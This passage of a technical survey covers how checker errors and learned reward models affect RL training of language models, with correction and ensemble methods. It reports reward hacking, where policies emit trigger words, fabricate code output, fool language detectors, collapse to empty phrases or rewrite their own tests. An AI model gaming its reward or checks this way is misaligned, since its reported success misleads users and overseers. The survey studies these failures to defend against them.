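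- **Ideal:** the checker makes almost no errors and accuracy rises normally.
- **Delay:** accuracy rises more slowly but ends up at a similar level.
- **Plateau:** accuracy rises and then levels off well below the clean run.
- **Collapse:** accuracy eventually falls, sometimes to almost nothing.

The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new sums after training:

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
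|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

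Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed training, but this can still produce a worse final model when training stops at a fixed step. Random rejections left OLMo 13.5 points below its run without reward errors.

The systematic false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy levelled off.

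The difference between the two trigger words comes from the behaviour that goes with them. With "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then worked through the sum as usual. Since the word guaranteed the reward, training did not push the models to fix their remaining mistakes. With "python", they wrote Python-like code that was never run and made up its output. Training reinforced this habit regardless of the answer, and the models stopped doing the arithmetic.

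### Which triggers are dangerous

Egashira and colleagues measure how closely a trigger is linked to real success by calculating its conditional advantage. They compute each response's advantage using the exact checker, then average over the responses that contain the trigger. Suppose a group has two right answers with advantages of +1 and two wrong answers with advantages of −1. A word that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of +0.33, while a word that appears only in a wrong answer has −1.

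The researchers ran about 60 more training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

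Phrases associated with correct answers caused training to plateau, even when they were fairly rare at first, because they spread along with correct reasoning. A common phrase associated with wrong answers caused training to collapse. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

A rare phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers did little harm, probably because the model learned to do the sums before it learned to use the phrase. Once nearly every response is right, including a trigger earns no extra reward. Similarly, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the reward error tied to that word had no effect on it.

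A trigger also has to be reliable for the policy to exploit it. When "python" earned the reward for a wrong answer only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, because a right answer always earned the reward. When it worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell and then began to recover after about 100 steps. Some flaws are hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the flaw only delayed training.

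In these experiments, a checker's J before training would have been a poor guide to how training turned out. Few responses contained "python" at first, so J was close to 1, yet training collapsed. Another checker rejected correct answers written in English, which put J close to 0, but both models still learned. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

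A reward with fewer errors can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted approximate answers whether they were too high or too low with checkers that accepted only one of the two. The one-sided checkers made fewer mistakes at first, but the models trained with them ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

The same patterns appeared across three random seeds and, in a shorter experiment, on a model with 32 billion parameters. But all of these results come from a single arithmetic task, and the researchers designed the checker's flaws themselves. Real checkers may have several flaws at once.

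### How often real checkers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for real checkers. The values of J in this table follow from their figures:

| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model on calibration sets | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

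Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on the checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically equivalent answers.

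Unit tests more often err by accepting incorrect code, because they cover only some cases. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, a program that repeatedly searched for loopholes got a known-incorrect repair past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. Tests written by language models can instead reject correct code. In one set, 61.9% of them rejected the correct repair.

Language-model judges also usually err towards accepting responses, and a policy can often exploit their mistakes. Some judges approve responses with almost no content, or responses that only sound like the start of careful reasoning. Using a larger judge does not reliably reduce this risk.

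A judge's accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a policy will learn from it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. However, Lv and colleagues trained models on open-ended questions with reward models that were 65%, 75% and 85% accurate, and found that the 75% model produced nearly as good a policy as the 85% model. Only the policy trained with the 65% model was clearly worse. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests in their coding experiments with a judge, and the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as the number.

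### Why the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi find that differences in the kind of error explain most of the conflicting results. The studies that found high tolerance used random flips, while Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes. The training set-up also matters. One study of random flips found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, but it trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

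Exploitable errors cause the most damage with real judges as well as artificial ones. In one experiment, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same empty phrase. In another, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed. But real false positives aren't always exploitable. When a policy trained on incomplete unit tests, its training reward was 8.4 points too high, but its accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

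The synthesis is more convincing about the direction of these effects than about their size. It takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A model that tolerates one kind of error may not tolerate another. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips that Qwen2.5-7B withstood. But in an experiment where six models first learned from examples that included some cheating, two Qwen models later exploited a flawed test during reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B did so little or not at all.

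## Can training correct for rewards known to be noisy?

If a developer knows how often a checker makes random errors, simple arithmetic can make its rewards right on average. Similar arithmetic works for randomly flipped preference labels. But GRPO's normalisation cancels the correction when there is only one reward. The correction also fails when errors depend on the question, as they do when the answer key is wrong.

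### Two ways to correct a reward

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. Random errors turn the true reward into the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward, on average. Solving for the true reward gives the backward correction:

corrected reward = (measured reward − false-positive rate) / J

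Suppose a checker has a 10% false positive rate and a 30% false negative rate, so J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. The correction changes a reward of 1 to (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5 and a reward of 0 to (0 − 0.1)/0.6 ≈ −0.17. A correct response gets 1.5 with 70% probability and −0.17 otherwise, which averages 1. An incorrect response gets 1.5 with 10% probability and −0.17 otherwise, which averages 0.

The forward correction instead changes how much each response counts in the policy update. An accepted response gets a weight equal to the false-negative rate, here 0.3, and a rejected response gets that rate minus 1, here −0.7. The average weights are:

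- right response: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0
- wrong response: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.6

In general, the average weight is 0 for right responses and −J for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely and, on average, doesn't directly push right ones up or down. Right responses still become more likely because the probabilities add up to one. The weights themselves don't depend on the false-positive rate, so training doesn't require an estimate of it.

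| | Accepted | Rejected | Average if right | Average if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reward | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction | 1.5 | −0.17 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.6 |

The forward weight is the measured reward minus 0.7. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update, so the uncorrected reward gives an average update in the right direction, with J times the strength. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the constant still matters because training uses small batches, clipping and a KL penalty. The backward correction also restores the strength of the update, which matters when the reward is weighed against a KL penalty or other rewards.

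### Why GRPO cancels the correction

If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, GRPO gives them advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The backward correction turns the rewards into 1.5, 1.5, −0.17 and −0.17, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.83. After normalisation, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 again.

Cai and colleagues replace GRPO's usual advantages with corrected values. For the backward correction, they take each response's corrected reward, subtract the average of the other responses' corrected rewards, and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they use the weights directly, without subtracting the group's mean.

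When the checker rejects every response in a group, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal, but the forward correction gives each response −0.7 and pushes the policy away from all of them. The forward correction also changes the normalisation, so comparing it with ordinary GRPO tests both changes at once.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) still subtracts the group's mean, but divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. To get this estimate, it subtracts the variance that the errors add from the variance of the corrected rewards. The estimate is unreliable in groups of five, the size used in the paper. With the error rates above, a group with four accepted responses has an estimated variance of −0.08, which the method has to replace with a positive number.

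They mostly use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the backward correction only divides every advantage by J, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the KL coefficient by J.

### Estimating the error rates

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by rechecking some rejected answers. A rule-based checker supplies the rewards, and each answer it rejects has a 10% chance of going to TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it rechecks. Then about 100 of the 600 rejected answers were right, so the false-negative rate is 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. They smooth this estimate over training steps because the rate can change as the policy changes.

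The calculation assumes that the rules never accept a wrong answer and that TinyV makes no mistakes. If TinyV also accepted 20% of the 500 wrong answers that the rules rejected, the estimate would rise to 200/(200 + 400), or 33%.

Before training, El Mansouri and colleagues measure how often the reward model accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. They set aside 20% of the training data, corrupt half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code, and count the reward model's mistakes. These artificial errors may be easier for a reward model to detect than the policy's own errors, and the measured rates stay fixed while the policy changes.

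Estimating J takes many more examples as J approaches zero. For an estimate within 10% with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 2,400 right and 2,400 wrong examples when J is 0.6, but about 88,000 of each when J is 0.1. The correction also magnifies random variation. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, it turns rewards of 1 and 0 into 6 and −4, so a few chance errors can dominate an update.

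### How well the corrections work

Cai and colleagues first added random errors to clean rewards, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. They then trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics. Both corrections brought average scores close to those from training with clean rewards.

They then used real checkers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem and five seeds. "Second checks" means that TinyV's verdict replaced the rejections it overturned:

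| Model | Before training | Rules only | Rules and second checks | Second checks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the rules alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but it did slightly worse than the rules alone on two of the four models when each model had eight attempts at a problem.

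Another experiment violated the assumption that errors are random. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. Training without correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%.

The uncorrected result is surprising because J was at least 0.35 for every format, and noise at that level should slow learning but not reverse it. GRPO's normalisation may be part of the explanation. If a group of eight wrong responses contains one false positive, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. A forward correction for 20% false negatives gives the false positive 0.2 and the others −0.8, so the false positive has much less weight. The gain from the correction may therefore come partly from dropping the normalisation,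 which would also explain why the forward correction worked about equally well when the researchers supplied the wrong false-negative rate.

El Mansouri and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, so their comparison changes only the correction. These are some of their results on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K:

| Model | False positives, false negatives | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Corrected rewards |
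|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in 27 of the 28 Dr. GRPO comparisons with artificial noise, which included larger models and harder problems. In the exception, which combined very tight clipping with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, the correction lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The size of the gain is less certain because the experiments used one fixed seed. Llama scored 5.3 points higher with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones. The paper suggests that the correction acts as a regulariser, but chance could also produce this gap.

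With real reward models, the correction raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were only 1.5 points on one model and 0.1 on the other.

El Mansouri and colleagues' runs with ordinary GRPO give an idea of how much scores vary by chance. With one reward model, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.5% without correction and 72.8% with a backward correction. By their own algebra, the normalisation should cancel this correction and make the two runs equivalent, so the 3.7-point gap is probably chance, although they take it as evidence that the standard deviation needs correcting too. Their full method scored 79.1%, only 2.6 points above the uncorrected run.

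### Flipped preference labels

Preference data has the same problem when annotators pick the wrong response or record their choice backwards. Suppose each label is flipped with probability ε. Let L be the DPO loss on a pair with the true label and L′ the loss with the label reversed. Training on the noisy labels minimises (1 − ε)L + εL′ on average, instead of L.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias by combining the loss on the observed label with the loss on its reverse. If the weights are a and b, the average of the combination is

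a[(1 − ε)L + εL′] + b[(1 − ε)L′ + εL]

For this to equal L, the terms in L must add up to 1 and the terms in L′ to 0. That gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on observed label − ε × loss on reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

The denominator is Youden's index for a label that is wrong equally often in both directions. With ε = 0.2, L = 0.4 and L′ = 1.1, the robust loss is 0.17 if the label is right and 1.33 if it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 1.33 = 0.4, which equals L, as it should.

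An older method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, which makes the policy less confident but doesn't remove the bias. Robust DPO, by contrast, keeps pushing the policy toward a pair's label however strongly the policy already agrees with it. With ε = 0.2, the push never falls below a third of the maximum push in ordinary DPO. The errors cancel across many pairs, but a large model that trains repeatedly on a small dataset could still learn the flipped labels.

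For simple policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that if a share ε of the labels is flipped, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% are flipped and 25 times when 40% are. They tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews 0.99 out of 1 on average with robust DPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. The test conditions favoured robust DPO because the flips were random, their rate was known, and the researchers had removed pairs with similar scores.

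*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a more recent test, with Qwen2.5-1.5B and the preference dataset UltraFeedback. The table shows how often each model beat one trained with DPO on clean labels, so 50% would mean that the flips did no harm. All the models trained for two epochs, and the robust and conservative methods used the true flip rate:

| Share of labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Conservative DPO |
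|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 45.9% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
| Middle | 41.7% | 46.6% | 36.6% |
| Highest | 34.5% | 40.0% | 29.9% |

Robust DPO recovered part of the loss at every level, while conservative DPO did worse than no correction.

People are more likely to mislabel some pairs than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flipped label depend on the pair. Robust and conservative DPO held up better than ordinary DPO, but a method that learned to predict which labels were flipped did best at every flip rate.

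### When one error rate is not enough

Correcting with a single set of error rates can fail when some answer keys are wrong. Suppose half of the questions have a wrong key. On these questions, the checker rejects every right response and accepts the wrong responses that match the key. If 30% of the wrong responses match, J is −0.3. On the other questions, J is 1. If the policy is equally accurate on both halves, the overall rates are 15% false positives and 50% false negatives, so J is 0.35. A correction based on these overall rates treats all questions alike, so it still pushes the policy towards the wrong answers in the key.

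Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on this kind of error. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with half of the labels replaced by the model's own mistakes, and gave the method the true error rates. The correction did not consistently improve on GRPO. On database queries with real annotation mistakes, models trained with the correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on repaired data.

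Errors that the policy can exploit pose a different problem, because J changes as the policy learns to exploit them. For the "python" trigger that Egashira and colleagues studied, J was close to 1 before training, so a correction based on that estimate would have done almost nothing. Later, nearly every wrong answer contained the word and J was close to 0. Updating the estimate would then mean dividing by a number near zero. Second checks on rejected answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the checker was accepting the wrong answers that contained the trigger.

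### Which remedies were tested against which errors

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested nearly all remedies against only one kind of error. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. The table gives examples from their survey:

| Remedy | Errors in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected updates | Random errors, format errors and real reward models | Helped, but failed on wrong labels that matched the model's mistakes |
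| Second check of rejections by TinyV | Right answers rejected by rules | Added 2.6 to 2.8 points |
| More accurate answer checker (xVerify) | Right answers rejected by rules | Added 0.8 points |
| Training a judge on known exploits | Empty or meaningless responses that the judge accepts | Prevented all eight collapses, but a new search still found exploits |
| Repairing the 18 worst test suites | Wrong programs that pass incomplete tests | Removed about half of the expected false positives |
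| Occasional use of an exact checker | Trigger words and similar flaws | Every 10 steps turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse took every 2 steps |
| Penalising an internal sign of cheating | Models that rewrite their own tests | Cut cheating from 99.9% to 24.9% |

TinyV's gains come from a different study. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, second checks without the forward correction lowered accuracy on three of four models, so whether second checks help also depends on the set-up.

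Corrected updates suit a checker that makes random errors at a measurable rate. Wrong labels need to be fixed at the source, which was the only remedy that worked for them in the survey. If the policy can exploit the checker's errors, developers have to fix the checker or limit how far the policy can exploit it. Developers can also combine several judges or reward models, but their errors often overlap. In one study, nine leading judge models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

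### Correcting several noisy rewards

Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. each corrected for noise in a single correctness reward. The same formulas predict that the correction matters more with several rewards, because random errors then also change the balance between objectives.

In the earlier example, a correctness checker with 20% false positives and 30% false negatives put the short wrong answer 0.5 points above the long right one, although they should tie. The backward correction turns the checker's rewards of 1 and 0 into 1.6 and −0.4, so the two answers tie on average. If GRPO sums the rewards before normalising, the normalisation can't cancel this correction, because the correction rescales only one of the rewards.

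The correction has no effect in GDPO, because GDPO normalises each reward separately. A developer would instead have to raise the weight applied to the noisy reward after normalisation, roughly doubling it for this checker and a policy that is right half the time. That restores the intended balance but also doubles the random variation from the least reliable reward.

When training sets a limit on violations, the developer can correct the measured violation rate in the same way before updating the limit's multiplier. For the safety classifier described earlier, this would recover the true rate of 3% from the measured 1.8%.

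Errors in different rewards may be correlated, for instance when the same judge model scores both accuracy and safety. This correlation doesn't bias a weighted sum of the rewards, as long as each reward's error rates don't depend on how the response scores on the other objectives. But it makes the sum more variable when the errors tend to go in the same direction.

A conditioned reward is more sensitive because it multiplies rewards together. Suppose a response fails on both accuracy and safety, and the judge wrongly passes it on each criterion with 10% probability but never rejects a good response. The backward correction leaves a reward of 1 unchanged and turns 0 into −0.11. If the two errors are independent, the product of the corrected rewards averages 0, the correct value. If they always occur together, the product averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.012, or about 0.11, so the bad response earns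 a positive reward on average even though each corrected score is right on average. To correct this, the developer would need to know the judge's error rate on each criterion and how often it makes both mistakes at once.

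## What stops a model from exploiting a learned reward model?

A learned reward model rarely has the stable error rates that those corrections need, because training steers the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Stopping training early and combining several reward models both help, but neither protects against a mistake that all the reward models share.

### Overoptimisation

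Overoptimisation is reward hacking against a learned reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the reference score instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

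They then optimised a policy against each small reward model in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the reference score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising. These curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: reference score = d × (α − β × d)

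reinforcement learning: reference score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial score is zero. The constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is not the KL coefficient). Roughly, α measures the early gain and β measures how fast the gain turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and the score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at d = 2, which means choosing among about 147 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

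Larger reward models and more training data raised the reference score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. A KL penalty didn't improve the reference score at any given divergence. It only stopped the policy sooner, much as ending training early would, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Reward caps, the limits discussed earlier, are also meant to stop the policy near the peak.

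One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the reference. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the reference. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, which the reference model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The reference model also makes errors, so these experiments measure the gap between two reward models rather than between a model and people.

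### Why the highest score is usually too high

Choosing the response with the highest noisy score favours overestimated responses, even if the scorer has no bias. Suppose ten responses all have a true quality of 5, and the reward model adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. Each response scores 5 on average, but the highest score is 6 unless all ten errors are negative, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. An eleventh response with a true quality of 5.5 would score 4.5 half the time, and would then almost always lose to one of the worse responses.

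For normally distributed quality and independent, normally distributed errors, Gao and colleagues give the average result:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true quality of about 1.8. With 10,000 responses, these averages rise to about 5.4 and 2.7. Half of the apparent gain is always error, but true quality keeps rising, so this kind of noise can't explain why the reference score falls.

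Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. Egashira and colleagues found the same division between random and systematic errors with faulty checkers.

### Three ways to combine reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same response. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one scores too highly should get lower scores from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The minimum here is taken over estimates of the same quality, unlike in the max-min methods for groups of people.

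The table applies the rules to invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 3, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 2.48 |
| Padded answer that fools four models | 5, 4, 5, 4, −1 | 3.4 | −1 | 0.88 |
| Unusual but excellent answer | 7, 5, 4, 1, 3 | 4.0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.00 |

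The mean ranks the padded answer above the ordinary one, and the two cautious rules reverse that order. They also rank the excellent answer below the ordinary one, because the reward models score it differently. None of the rules detects the problem with the last response.

The arbitrary constants in preference-trained scores don't affect how the mean ranks responses to one prompt, but they can cause the minimum to always come from whichever model happens to score low. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

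Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, using a larger reward model for the reference score. They flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between annotators. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, while the mean did when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL coefficient of 0.01 to remove it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

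Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned five reward models from each. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On summaries of Reddit posts, the highest-scoring of 64 responses beat the original policy's response in 90% of cases with the first kind of ensemble, 87.3% with the second and 85.3% with a single reward model. Taking the minimum of the members' rewards was generally worse than the other ways of combining them, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

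Even in the most varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, presumably because summaries that make fewer claims tend to contain fewer errors. All five reward models gave these changes high scores, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

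### Deriving the rules from a distribution over rewards

Researchers chose between these rules mostly by trial and error until Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derived them from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over the rewards a response might deserve, and ask what single number training should use.

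One answer comes from marginalising, which means averaging over the unknown reward. With β as the KL coefficient again, the best policy reweights the reference model by exp(r/β). Averaging that factor over the possible rewards gives

effective reward = β × log(average of exp(r/β))

The exponential gives extra weight to high values, so uncertainty raises the effective reward. If a response's true reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and β is 1, its effective reward is 1.43, although its average is 1. Training this way would push the policy toward responses with uncertain rewards, which developers worried about reward hacking want to avoid.

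The other answer comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which prepares for the worst distribution near the estimated one. An imaginary adversary may shift probability towards low rewards, but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The result is the same formula with two signs changed:

effective reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

The same response now gets 0.57. A larger β limits the adversary more, so the formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. For a normal distribution with variance σ², it equals the mean minus σ²/(2β), which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

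Hahami and colleagues suggest this as a default because it leaves developers one less setting to tune. But it ties caution about the reward to the KL coefficient, which is often very small. The 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath* gives λ = 12.5, and the ordinary good answer in the table would then score −0.4, although no reward model gave it less than 2. The exact formula never goes below the lowest score, but at that β it is nearly the minimum rule. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients can differ, in which case someone has to choose the second one. They point out that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%, and that the variance is useful only if it tracks real mistakes. Their paper has no experiments, so it is useful mainly because it states the assumptions behind each rule.

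*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the true one. In five simulated environments, its policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with ORPO, an earlier method.

### Does caution punish good new answers?

The excellent answer in the table loses out because it is unusual. This is a drawback, since training is meant to find better responses than the policy already writes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling, subtracts a penalty designed to be large for atypical responses. Such a penalty works if high-scoring atypical responses are mostly exploits, but hurts if many of them are improvements.

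Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the problem lies in preparing for the worst possible reward. They minimise the worst possible regret instead, where regret is the gap between the policy and the best policy for the same set of rewards. Suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the estimates may be wrong by 0.5 in total:

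| Goal | First response | Second response | Third response | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Best worst-case reward | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.35 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.21 |

The policy that maximises worst-case reward splits its probability evenly between the top two responses, even though one of them scored higher. Minimising regret makes more use of that difference in scores. In training, it amounts to a bonus for responses that have a high reward but a low probability under the policy, so it encourages some responses that an ordinary pessimistic rule would discourage.

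Wang and colleagues report a peak reference score of 1.43 with this method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for standard DRO. This is good evidence that pessimism can do more harm than good, at least in their set-up. However, the comparison uses peak scores on one benchmark, and a developer without a reference score wouldn't know when training had reached the peak. The bonus also doesn't distinguish rare good answers from rare exploits. If the allowance for error is large enough, the best policy under the theory is to choose uniformly among all possible responses, most of which are nonsense, so the method still depends on a sensible allowance. Wang and colleagues increase it as the policy moves away from the reference model.

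*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can amplify reward hacking once the policy starts learning from its own responses, if those responses differ from the reward model's training data.

### When reward models share their errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection an ensemble gives when its errors overlap. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

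σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

This is the variance that J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent reward models would have. The table gives that effective number:

| Correlation between errors | 4 reward models | 8 reward models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of reward models can do better than two independent ones. In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, consistent with the earlier finding that nine judges provided about two independent votes.

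If reward errors don't have very heavy tails, picking the response with the highest mean score from K candidates overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean error. This excludes any constant error shared by all responses to the prompt. For K = 100 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the bound is 3.0 with one reward model. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 2.4 with four models and 2.1 with unlimited models. The bound grows slowly with K, and the actual overstatement may be smaller.

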